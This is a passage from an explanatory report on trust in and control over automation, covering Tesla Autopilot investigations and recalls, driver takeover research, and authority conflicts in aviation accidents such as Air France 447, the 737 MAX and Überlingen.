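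Tesla nonetheless sued to overturn the decision. In its complaint, quoted by Gizmodo, Tesla says the DMV "wrongfully and baselessly labels Tesla a false advertiser". According to Asianet Newsable, Tesla also argues that the department never proved that consumers were confused about whether the cars needed a driver.

This argument has some merit, since the IIHS survey gave people only the system's name, and buyers learn much more than that. But the surveys in the British review included owners, who were also often wrong about what Autopilot could do. It is harder to show that the name was responsible, because drivers of other makes also overestimate their systems, and the IIHS's volunteers did not stay attentive with Volvo's system, despite its far more modest name, "Pilot Assist".

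### The Autopilot investigation

The most detailed official inquiry into over-trust also concerns Autopilot, which combines adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, a lane-keeping system. NHTSA opened the investigation in August 2021 and expanded it in June 2022 to examine whether Autopilot undermined the driver's supervision.

Investigators analysed 956 crashes reported up to the end of August 2023. They set aside 489, for example because Autopilot had been off, another vehicle was at fault or there was too little information. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three types:

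| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
| The car left a slippery road | 145 |
| The driver accidentally switched off Autosteer and the car left the road | 111 |

The 211 frontal crashes are the clearest evidence of inattention. NHTSA had enough data on 109 of them to estimate how long the hazard had been visible, and in 59 of those the hazard was visible for at least five seconds. An attentive driver at motorway speed can stop in that time.

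Mode confusion may have been the main problem in the 111 accidental cancellations. A driver who moved the steering wheel far enough switched off Autosteer, but the cruise control stayed on. The car therefore kept its speed and felt much as it had before, while nobody was steering. A driver could make this error without over-trusting Autopilot, so it would be wrong to attribute all 467 crashes to over-trust.

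NHTSA compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' systems and concluded that it controlled much of the driving but had weak measures to keep the driver engaged. This control and how easy Autopilot was to switch on encouraged drivers to trust it. This led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes", including at least 13 fatal crashes in which misuse apparently played a role.

NHTSA's argument depends mostly on the word "foreseeable". NHTSA holds that if a manufacturer can predict that many people will ignore an instruction, the design has to allow for it. Tesla describes Autopilot as a Level 2 system that works under the driver's direct supervision, and the car displays a message to keep hands on the wheel when the driver switches it on. On this view, a driver who looks away has ignored a clear instruction. The experiments on warnings favour NHTSA's position, because people who knew that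 a machine was fallible still failed to check it.

But the investigation can't show that Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall. The 467 crashes aren't adjusted for miles driven, and some of these drivers might also have looked at their phones in an ordinary car. NHTSA was examining whether the system had a safety defect, which doesn't require comparing crash rates.

### The recall and what followed

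In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. Its recall report accepted that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", although Tesla stated that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. The company sent the remedy to the cars as a software update, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) divides into five parts:

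- an option to switch on Autopilot with one pull of the stalk, in which case accidentally cancelling Autosteer also cancels the cruise control, and the car slows noticeably
- stricter demands on the driver's attention near traffic lights and stop signs away from motorways
- closer monitoring just after she switches Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings
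- larger and higher warning text on some models

NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened a new one the same day into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes known by then in cars with the new software, none with a recorded injury. Nine were frontal crashes, six happened on slippery roads and five followed an accidental cancellation. All three types of crash had therefore continued after the recall, but without knowing how far the cars had driven, we can't tell whether they had become rarer.

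The agency also has doubts about the design of the remedy. Owners of existing cars had to find the single-pull option in a menu and turn it on, and they could turn it off again, even while driving. The drivers most likely to need it don't realise that they might confuse the modes, so they have no reason to look for it. When NHTSA's test centre covered the camera that watches the driver, it found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.

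NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8%, had received the remedy by the end of 2025. That is an excellent rate for a recall, but it measures installation and does not show whether drivers now pay more attention. As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have closed its inquiry into that question. In March 2026, it upgraded a separate investigation of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility to a more thorough stage.

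### Distrust and disuse

People can also trust a machine too little, and the resulting harm is harder to see. When a driver switches off automatic emergency braking and has a crash it would have prevented, no investigator visits. Parasuraman and Riley blamed this disuse largely on false alarms. Hospital staff who dismiss drug alerts by habit are an example.

The Department for Transport found several studies in which drivers with little trust in partial automation used it less. One group of researchers describes a loop in which a sceptical driver avoids the system, never sees it work, and so remains sceptical. There is no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, so these drivers may not be giving up much safety, whereas a driver who turns off emergency braking gives up much more.

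A single visible mistake can make people reluctant to use an automated system. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose between a forecasting algorithm and a human forecaster, often themselves. Those who had seen the algorithm make errors were less willing to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. Drivers seem more forgiving. In two Japanese simulator studies in the British review, trust fell after a failure but tended to recover once the system had worked properly for a while. Explaining the system's limits beforehand reduced the loss of trust when the system reached one of those limits, but not when it malfunctioned.

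Doctors sometimes trust AI too much and sometimes too little. The physicians in Pakistan accepted too much of GPT-4o's faulty advice, while the American physicians who diagnosed cases with GPT-4 seem to have accepted too little of its good advice. A general warning to trust AI less would help with the first problem but make the second worse.

Suppose again that an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right and a doctor alone gets 80. A warning makes her reject 20 of the AI's answers, but she picks them roughly at random, so 18 of them are right. She gets 16 of those 20 cases right herself, and the total falls to 88. Now suppose she learns which kinds of case the AI handles badly and distrusts it only on those. She still rejects 20 answers, but they include 8 of the AI's 10 errors. Even if these cases are hard and she gets only 14 of the 20 right, the total rises to 92.

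## Taking back control from automation

Even a driver who knows exactly what her car can't do has to take over when it reaches that limit. To do so, she has to notice that something needs her attention, look at the road, understand the situation, decide what to do, act, and then stabilise the car. Any of these steps can fail while the others succeed. A driver might notice a chime at once and grab the wheel within a second, but steer into a lane she hasn't checked.

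How much help she gets with these steps depends on what starts the takeover:

- In a takeover on request, the car signals that she must take control. This helps her notice, but she still has to find out what the problem is.
- In a takeover that the driver starts, she may want to leave the motorway, or she may dislike how fast the car is approaching a queue. She has usually understood the situation before she touches the controls.
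- After a silent failure, the car gives no signal because it hasn't detected the problem. She has to notice from the road alone that it isn't going to react, often while expecting that it will.

Drivers also turn automation off by accident. One Tesla owner quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* found it hard to avoid switching Autopilot off when moving the wheel to show that someone was holding it.

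Some takeover requests come so late that they are hardly better for the driver than a silent failure. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests in which two cars issued the request only about half a second before they left their lane.

### How long a takeover takes

Takeover time is the time from the takeover request to the start of manual driving, but researchers disagree about when manual driving starts. Some say it starts when the driver's hands return to the wheel. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, defines the start as the driver's first deliberate input, such as pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way down.

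At 30 metres per second, a takeover that lasts five seconds uses up 150 metres of road.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, measured how long drivers take to resume control when there is no urgency. Twenty-six people in a simulator, travelling at 70 mph (113 km/h), either read a newspaper or monitored the automation until they received a signal to take over. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The car travelled about 60 metres during the fastest takeover and about 800 metres, or half a mile, during the slowest.

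Nothing on the road required these drivers to hurry, so they may have been able to react faster than their slowest times suggest. On the other hand, the requests to take over came every 30 to 45 seconds, so the drivers had more reason to expect one than they would on a long motorway trip. Reading the newspaper made takeovers slower on average and more variable.

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation, most of them done in simulators. According to Liang and colleagues, mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72. Drivers took over much faster when the situation was urgent. They were also quicker when they weren't holding a device and when the request combined a visual signal with sound or vibration. Age had no consistent effect.

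An average of 2.72 seconds is a poor basis for design because a few drivers take far longer than the rest. If nine drivers take 2 seconds and a tenth takes 12, the mean is 3 seconds. A car that allowed everyone 3 seconds would give the first nine enough time, but it would travel another 270 metres at motorway speed before the tenth was ready. Stanton therefore advises designers to accommodate "the full range of response times", quoted in the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017).

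### How much time the car should give

The time budget is the time from the request until the car would reach the problem at its present speed. Researchers often test a budget of 7 seconds, which is 210 metres at 30 metres per second. If the lane ahead is blocked and the driver brakes at 8 metres per second every second, as in the earlier examples, she needs 56 metres to stop, so she must start braking within 5.1 seconds of the request. If she starts after 6 seconds, she is still within the budget but hits the obstacle at about 74 km/h.

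The time budget has to cover both the takeover and whatever the person taking over does next. The studies that Liang and colleagues compare recommend budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. On average, this leaves a buffer of 6 seconds after a takeover of 2.65 seconds.

A request to take over can also come too early. A driver who gets one long before she can see any reason for it may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car predict how long each driver will need, from signs like where she is looking and what is in her hands, and then add a buffer. That seems sensible, but a wrong prediction would be most dangerous for the slow drivers the method is supposed to help.

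A car can give a long warning only if it knows about the problem early, as it can with a tunnel or motorway exit on its map. To give 15 seconds' warning of a stopped vehicle while travelling at 30 metres per second, the car would have to recognise the vehicle from 450 metres away, about eight times the distance it needs for an emergency stop. Designers can therefore accommodate drivers who are slow to take over much more easily in planned takeovers than in emergencies.

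### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

Drivers with short time budgets tend to take over quickly but poorly. They brake or steer, often too hard, before they have had time to understand the situation. Judged by reaction time alone, such a takeover would score better than one in which the driver spent another second checking the mirrors.

Drivers also don't regain control of the car as soon as they press the button to take over. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* measured the two steps separately in 540 takeovers. Drivers took 3.1 seconds on average to press the button, and the slowest took 5.6. They then needed another 3.9 seconds on average to regain control, and in one case 21.2 seconds. Most of the variation came after the button press, which is where many studies stop measuring.

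Attention takes even longer to recover. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026), in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, cite an on-road study in which drivers took at least 15 seconds to watch the road ahead as much as they did in normal driving. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 450 metres in 15 seconds.

The quality of a takeover is hard to measure with a single number. A driver who brakes violently keeps a longer time to collision with the car in front, but the driver behind may not be able to stop. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) found in a simulator experiment that the type of hazard affected takeovers more than whether the driver was also talking or doing a memory task. Takeovers involving a pedestrian were longer and more variable than those involving a stationary crash scene.

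### Takeovers on real roads

Most of these results come from simulators, where the experimenter decides when the takeover happens. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) instead collected 16,446 takeovers from the everyday driving of 364 people in cars with driver assistance. Each recording covers the ten seconds before and after the system switched off, and includes video of the road and data on the car's speed, pedals and steering.

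In about 60% of the clips, the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping at a light or sign. These are ordinary reasons to take over, so they are weak evidence about safety. Wang and Zhou excluded these clips, along with unclear cases, and analysed 6,206 takeovers in which the car continued in its lane or behind another vehicle.

In 65.6% of cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the system disengaged. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds. This order partly reflects how carmakers design the controls, since pressing the brake commonly switches the system off. Even so, the disengagement time that the car records often differs from the time when the driver began to respond.

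In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

This does not mean that 78.5% of the takeovers made things worse. A car that has started to brake goes on closing the gap for a while, and its time to collision can fall even if the driver is braking hard enough. If *s* is the gap, *c* the closing speed and *b* the rate at which braking reduces that speed, then

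change in time to collision per second = −1 + *sb*/*c*²

Time to collision therefore rises only when *b* is greater than *c*²/*s*, but half that much braking is enough to avoid a crash. Suppose a driver is 40 metres behind a slower car and closing at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is 4 seconds. If she reduces the closing speed by 1.5 metres per second every second, the time to collision falls to 3 seconds before rising again, and she ends up nearly 7 metres behind the other car.

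Drivers also take over because a situation is already getting worse. Wang and Zhou found that drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster, relative to the gap, than a model of human braking predicted. The recordings can't show what would have happened if the driver had left the system on. But the car was often still closing dangerously when the driver took control, so Wang and Zhou reasonably conclude that collision-avoidance systems should keep assessing the danger while the driver's braking builds up.

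They also reviewed 749 takeovers that looked dangerous, such as those with a very short time to collision. In 97 of these, the vehicle ahead was visible in the video but missing from the car's sensor records, late to appear in them, or inconsistent with them. These cases may include silent failures that a driver caught in time, though the records don't show which part of the system was responsible.

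Some of the recordings came from the researchers' own driving around Tampa, Florida, and the rest from volunteers who log their trips with openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners can add to their cars, so the drivers were not a random sample. People who log their trips this way probably know more about automation than most drivers, and some contributed far more clips than others. In about a third of the clips, openpilot was in control instead of the manufacturer's system.

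A larger limitation is that every clip contains a takeover. Drivers who should have intervened but didn't are missing from the data, so the study can't show how often people fail to take over. The released video also faces the road, so it doesn't show whether drivers had been watching the road.

Experiments are needed to compare supervising automation with ordinary driving. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers supervising the automation responded to hazards later, and with less time to collision, than when driving themselves. Most drivers slowed down in anticipation when driving manually, but with the automation on they tended to wait for the hazard to develop.

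### Drivers who saw the object and hit it

A driver may respond late because they are looking elsewhere, but *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) showed that drivers can also fail while looking straight at the hazard. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) analysed the same drivers' movements in detail in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*.

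Seventy-six people each spent half an hour supervising a Volvo on a Swedish test track. The car followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h and appeared to drive itself, although a safety driver in the back seat was controlling it. The researchers had told participants that they were responsible for supervising the car and that it might not respond to objects in the lane. If participants looked away for too long, the car displayed a reminder.

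Then the vehicle in front suddenly changed lanes. Either a stationary dummy car or a rubbish bag was about 60 metres ahead, or three seconds away. Participants had briefly been able to see it from further back. The test car neither braked nor warned them. A driver who started braking at 8 m/s² within about 1.9 seconds could have stopped from 70 km/h in time, and steering around the object would have allowed her longer.

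Twenty-one of the 76 participants (28%) hit the object. All but one participant had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. None of the 21 braked, about half never began to steer, and a third never touched the wheel.

Requiring participants to keep their hands on the wheel did not reduce crashes. Nine of the 30 participants with this requirement crashed (30%), compared with 12 of the 46 without it (26%). Those who crashed differed from the others in their beliefs about the car. Nearly all of the 21 said afterwards that they had expected it to act. All 21 were among the 46 participants who reported high trust in its ability to handle the situation, and none of the 26 with low trust crashed.

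Participants rated their trust after the event, so the crash may have influenced their answers. They were also on a closed track with a test leader in the car, and some may have assumed that the researchers wouldn't let them get hurt. The 28% is therefore not an estimate of how often drivers would crash on a real road. But drivers there could easily make the same mistake of seeing an obstacle, waiting for the car to deal with it and running out of time.

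This is a problem for rules that require a driver to be "attentive". Several of these drivers were attentive when they crashed, if the word means having their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. A standard that also required drivers to understand that they have to act would be better but much harder to check, because a camera can record where a driver is looking but not what she expects the car to do.

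Watching the road still matters, since an earlier analysis of the same experiments found that 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to it during the half hour before. Reminders kept their eyes on the road at the end but did not correct their expectations. Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either not depend on the driver at all or make it unmistakable that the car is only assisting her. The second option is difficult if half an hour of smooth driving can outweigh explicit instructions.

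### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. Without reliable readings, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, so two co-pilots had to take over. About four and a half minutes later the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board (AeroSafety World, 2012).

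The co-pilots noticed the disconnection and took control quickly. But the pilot flying pulled the nose up, and in less than a minute the aircraft had left the conditions in which it could fly safely. It stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds without the pilots recognising the stall or recovering from it. Neither had called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure.

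The BEA, the French accident investigation agency, attributed the excessive control movements to "the startle effect and the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection", as quoted by FlightGlobal. The takeover failed when the co-pilots could not make sense of the situation. Unlike a driver with three seconds to avoid an obstacle, they had minutes, but their early actions turned a loss of airspeed readings into a much worse problem that was even harder for them to understand.

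Neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude, where an aircraft needs delicate handling, so they may never have had the skill they needed, rather than having lost it through disuse. They also had to take over at a bad moment, because the fault that disconnected the autopilot had deprived them of reliable airspeed readings. Heavy rain can cause the same problem in a car if it obscures the view of both the camera and the driver.

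### If nobody takes over

A driver who is asleep, ill or absorbed in something else may not respond to a request to take over. The car then has to keep going, stop in its lane or try to reach a safer place.

Continuing to drive works only as long as the automation can handle the road, which is doubtful if it has just signalled the driver to take over. Slowing down at least reduces the speed of any crash and gives the driver more time. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that slows by 3 metres per second each second takes ten seconds and 150 metres to stop, and the driver can still take over before it stops.

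Stopping in the lane moves much of the danger to other people. In a traffic jam, the drivers behind are moving slowly and expect to stop. But both drivers and crash-avoidance systems have trouble with a stationary car on an open motorway at night, as the San Antonio crash showed. Reaching the hard shoulder is usually safer, but the car has to find a gap and change lanes without help, possibly with a failing sensor.

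UN Regulation 157, the international rule for Level 3 lane-keeping systems, calls this last resort a minimum risk manoeuvre. The rule originally limited such systems to 60 km/h. An amendment adopted in 2022 allows up to 130 km/h, but only if the car can change lanes during the manoeuvre. This condition is sensible because stopping in the lane is more dangerous when the surrounding traffic is faster.

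Two crashes in October 2025, each of which killed a Tesla driver, show the danger of being stationary on a motorway, although the cars may not have been making fallback stops. The journalist Fred Lambert matched the crashes to reports Tesla filed with NHTSA. In Florida, a 2020 Model 3 was stationary in the centre lane of Interstate 4 at about 9:25 p.m. when a lorry knocked it into another lorry. In Mesa, Arizona, a pickup ran into the back of another 2020 Model 3 on a motorway shortly after 3 a.m.

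*A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) quotes the report on the Arizona car, which lists the driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" and the car as "Stopped" at 0 mph. The Florida report has the same entries. Florida state troopers could not say why the car had stopped, according to *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway was using FSD/Autopilot* (Lambert, 2026).

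The public versions of the reports don't explain it either. Tesla had the description of each crash, the software version and the system's operating area blacked out as confidential business information (Popa, 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*). The reporting rule also covers any Level 2 system that was on within 30 seconds of the impact, so a report alone does not establish that the automation stopped the car. Without these details, nobody outside Tesla and the regulator can tell whether the two crashes have a common cause or what the drivers were doing. That is a good reason to publish the descriptions, because a stop that the software initiated would need a different remedy from one that the driver caused.

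### The market for Level 3

Level 3 depends on takeovers more than any other level, and few carmakers have sold it. Bazilinskyy and colleagues name two commercially available systems, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot and BMW's Personal Pilot. They also report that some unnamed manufacturers have recently paused their Level 3 systems, so these two may no longer be available in new cars.

The manufacturers gave three reasons: few customers wanted Level 3, the hardware was expensive, and the systems worked only in narrow conditions. These reasons are connected. Poor weather, roadworks, tunnels, merging lanes and darkness can all fall outside those conditions, and each may trigger a request to take over. Requests every few minutes would make the system less useful to a driver who has paid thousands to read during her commute.

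A driver may not make full use of her right to stop watching the road. Bazilinskyy and colleagues took eight professional driving assessors through real traffic jams in a car that appeared to have a Level 3 system but was driven by a hidden person. The assessors knew that they didn't have to watch the road while the system was on, but they generally kept monitoring the traffic and often anticipated problems before the car signalled them to take over. They were experts, on short trips, and had to describe their thoughts aloud, which probably kept them more alert than ordinary owners would be after a month.

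The regulation remains in force in more than 50 countries and other contracting parties, and at least some of the pauses are supposed to be temporary. Some manufacturers plan to bring Level 3 back when the technology improves, or to go straight to Level 4. At Level 4 they would no longer have to predict how long a driver will take to respond, but they can't sell a Level 4 car until it can handle the whole fallback itself.

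## Who has the last word when person and machine disagree

In most takeovers, control passes from the machine to the person without a contest. But sometimes the two call for opposite actions at the same moment, and only one can have its way. Final authority is the power to determine what happens then. Designers can assign it in three ways:

- The person can always override the machine. Pressing the brake cancels a car's cruise control.
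- The machine can refuse or limit the person's input. A lorry's speed limiter holds it at a set speed however hard the driver presses the accelerator.
- Both act on the same control at once, as a driver and a lane-keeping system do on the steering wheel.

In the third design, whichever side pushes harder wins, so the designers in effect decide who has the last word when they choose how hard the machine can push.

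If one side must always have the last word, it should be the one that makes fewer harmful errors. Suppose that in 10,000 emergencies a machine chooses the wrong action 10 times and a person 100 times, never both in the same emergency, and that every error does equal harm. Then 10 emergencies go wrong if the machine always has the last word, compared with 100 if the person does.

Letting the last word shift between person and machine can prevent more errors than always giving it to the same one. Suppose the machine has two sensors, which contradict each other in 20 of the emergencies. In those 20, the machine makes 8 of its 10 errors and the person makes only one. If the person has the last word when the sensors disagree and the machine has it otherwise, only three emergencies go wrong. But this works only if the system can recognise bad sensor data and the person is ready when authority suddenly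 passes to her.

### Hard limits at Airbus, soft limits at Boeing

The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first airliner with full flight envelope protection. The flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads at which an aircraft can fly safely. The pilot's sidestick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces and normally keep the aircraft inside the envelope. If the pilot pulls the stick all the way back, the computers raise the nose as far as they can without stalling the aircraft or exceeding 2.5 g. They also stop it banking more than 67 degrees.

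These are hard limits, which the pilot can't cross by pushing harder. Boeing chose soft limits for its 777. When a pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees, for example, the control wheel pushes back, but she can overcome the resistance with enough force.

The case for hard limits is that they let a pilot use the aircraft's full performance without fear of breaking it. A pilot swerving to avoid another aircraft has no time to approach the limit gradually, and few airline pilots have flown at 2.5 g, so most wouldn't recognise it. In January 2009, an A320 lost both engines over New York and landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. The limits meant the captain could pull the stick fully back just before landing without risking a stall.

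Hard limits can also protect an aircraft from its pilot. In November 2001 the first officer of an Airbus A300, an older model without such limits, moved the rudder back and forth so violently after take-off from New York that the tail fin broke off. The crash killed 265 people.

The case for soft limits is that designers can't foresee every emergency. In 1985, a China Airlines 747 lost power in one engine and went into a dive. Pulling out took about 5 g, roughly twice the aircraft's design limit, and damaged the tail, but everyone survived. If a computer had allowed only 2.5 g, the aircraft might have hit the sea. Airbus replied that an A320 would never have gone into the dive, because its computers would have kept it level despite the failed engine. Both points could be right, since hard limits may prevent many of the emergencies in which a pilot would need to exceed them.

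A hard limit, however, depends on accurate sensors. In October 2008 a faulty unit on a Qantas A330 sent the flight computers false readings of the angle at which the wings met the air. The computers reacted as if the aircraft were about to stall and pushed the nose down, injuring more than 100 people. The captain pulled back on his stick, but the aircraft did not respond at first.

When Airbus computers detect that their data are unreliable, they drop some of the protections and leave more to the pilots. This resembles the flexible rule in the example above, but it can leave pilots without a protection they need. Air France 447 lost its stall protection along with its airspeed readings, and the co-pilots then stalled the aircraft.

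Hard limits seem best where the boundary is physical, the sensors are reliable and a pilot would rarely have a good reason to exceed it. Comparing the two manufacturers' accident records would be a poor way to judge which policy is safer, because their aircraft differ in many other ways and accidents in which these limits are a deciding factor are very rare.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowers the nose by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

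According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the original version of MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. A high reading from just one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors could trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabilizer's movement at any time with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS lowered the nose again.

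On 29 October 2018, the left sensor of a Lion Air MAX leaving Jakarta read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. During the last six minutes of the flight, MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times. The crew countered each movement, but only partly for the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

A different crew had survived the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several nose-down movements, the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the motor that moves the stabilizer. He turned the motor back on, the problem returned almost immediately, and he disconnected it again. The crew adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight.

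On 10 March 2019, the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX also appear to have used the cutout switches. But the stabilizer was still tilted nose-down when they did so, and they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric adjustments, which suggests the motor had been reconnected. Five seconds later MCAS acted again, and the aircraft went into its final dive. All 157 people on board died.

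The pilots formally had final authority throughout. MCAS never blocked their inputs, and they could have disconnected its motor at any time. But each correction they made with the switches on the control wheel held for only five seconds, so they had to keep repeating it while trying to work out what was wrong. This made their authority of little use while they didn't understand the problem.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted nose-down movement and deal with it promptly, so it classified the hazard as "major", a less serious category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". When it tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, it moved the stabilizer but didn't reproduce the sensor fault behind the movement. The test pilots therefore didn't face the fault's other effects, including speed and altitude disagreement alerts and a control column that shakes to warn of a stall. The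 NTSB found that the crews on all three real flights did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

The crews also lacked information. An alert meant to warn them when the two angle sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft, and the House Transportation Committee's report on the MAX has a chapter on this failure. Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash blamed the design but also faulted the pilots, according to the Anchorage Daily News (2019). The first officer did not follow a checklist that could have stopped MCAS.

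Both aircraft would probably have been saved if a pilot's correction had turned MCAS off instead of pausing it. Boeing's revised software comes close to this. MCAS now turns on only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabilizer so far that pilots can't compensate with the control column.

The Lion Air crew needed a machine that was easier to overrule, but the same rule would do harm when the software is right and the pilot is wrong. In February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop slowed almost to a stall near Buffalo, New York. Its stick pusher, a device that pushes the control column forward to lower the nose, activated correctly, but it was too easy to overrule, and the captain pulled back against it. The aircraft crashed, killing 50 people.

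Requiring both sensors to agree avoids this dilemma better than changing whether the pilot or the machine prevails. It would have kept MCAS off in both MAX crashes and would not have disabled the stick pusher at Buffalo, where the stall was real. But both sensors can fail together, for example if they freeze, and the protection might then act when it shouldn't or fail to act when the crew need it.

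### Überlingen

In 2002, pilots over the German town of Überlingen had to choose between conflicting instructions from the traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS) and an air traffic controller. TCAS uses radio signals between aircraft to detect when two are too close, then tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. It works only if the pilots comply, because they do the flying.

On the night of 1 July, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people, most of them children, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were approaching each other at 36,000 feet. The controller in Zurich, working alone at two screens, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction, while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended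 and collided at about 34,900 feet, and everyone on board died.

Putting TCAS first or putting the controller first would have worked that night if both crews had followed the same rule. Under TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. Under the controller, the Boeing would probably have stayed at 36,000 feet, since he had given it no instruction, and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below. The German investigators found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory.

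It is better to give TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, priority over the controller, because it coordinates the two aircraft within seconds and the controller doesn't know which instructions it has issued. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots should follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do the opposite. The rule could have come before the 2002 Überlingen collision, since two Japan Airlines jets had narrowly missed each other in January 2001 after one crew followed a controller's mistaken instruction instead of TCAS.

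Pilots are supposed to follow TCAS over the controller, but in some cases that would be dangerous. TCAS can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder, the device that answers its signals, and a descent it orders could take an aircraft into a mountain. The rule therefore lets pilots refuse if following TCAS would endanger the aircraft, and warnings about terrain or a stall take priority over it.

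### Katy, Texas

At about 8 p.m. on 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 failed to make the required right turn at the end of a residential street in Katy, near Houston. It drove straight through the front of a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told sheriff's officers that the car's driver-assistance system had been on, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026).

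The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) gives preliminary findings on a crash in which the driver engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's Level 2 system, then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car crashed at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. It had more than five times the kinetic energy it would have had at the limit.

Fortune (2026) reported these findings as a sign that the software was not to blame. That seems right about the acceleration, if the recorded data are correct. But the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary findings don't explain why the driver pressed the pedal. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on 1 July (Covering Katy). The victim's family is suing Tesla, alleging in part that the system failed to detect the end of the road and stop (TTNews, 2026). The lawsuit raises the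 separate question of whether the car should have followed the driver's pedal input.

As in most cars, the driver of the Tesla had final authority over speed. If the car had capped its speed at 50 mph on the street, where the limit was 30 mph, it would have had less than half as much energy at impact. If it had also braked for the end of the road, it might not have reached the house.

A soft limit would probably have made no difference. Since July 2024, all new cars in the European Union have had intelligent speed assistance, which warns the driver or holds the car back at the speed limit. She can override it by pressing the accelerator harder. This works for a driver who hasn't noticed her speed, but it can't stop one who presses the pedal to the floor, whether on purpose or because she mistakes it for the brake.

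Drivers sometimes need to override the car by pressing the accelerator. When Teslas braked for no reason on motorways, their drivers usually cancelled the braking this way. If the accelerator hadn't worked, the cars would have kept slowing in front of fast traffic. A driver might also have to accelerate hard to clear a level crossing or get out of the way of a lorry.

The most promising compromise is a narrow hard limit. On a residential street, a car could block full acceleration far above the speed limit but still respond to an ordinary press of the pedal. The limit would not apply on motorways. It would sometimes block acceleration the driver needs, because maps contain errors and a driver may be fleeing an attacker. Whether it would save more people than it harmed depends on how often drivers floor the pedal by mistake and how often they have good reason to, and the Katy crash doesn't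 establish either frequency.

### Mode confusion

The Katy crash also shows how hard it can be to say who was in control. The driver said the system was engaged. According to TTNews, Tesla's head of AI said it wasn't, because the driver had overridden it. According to the NTSB, the driver had engaged the system and then overridden it. A driver who knows only that the system is on could easily misjudge what it will still do.

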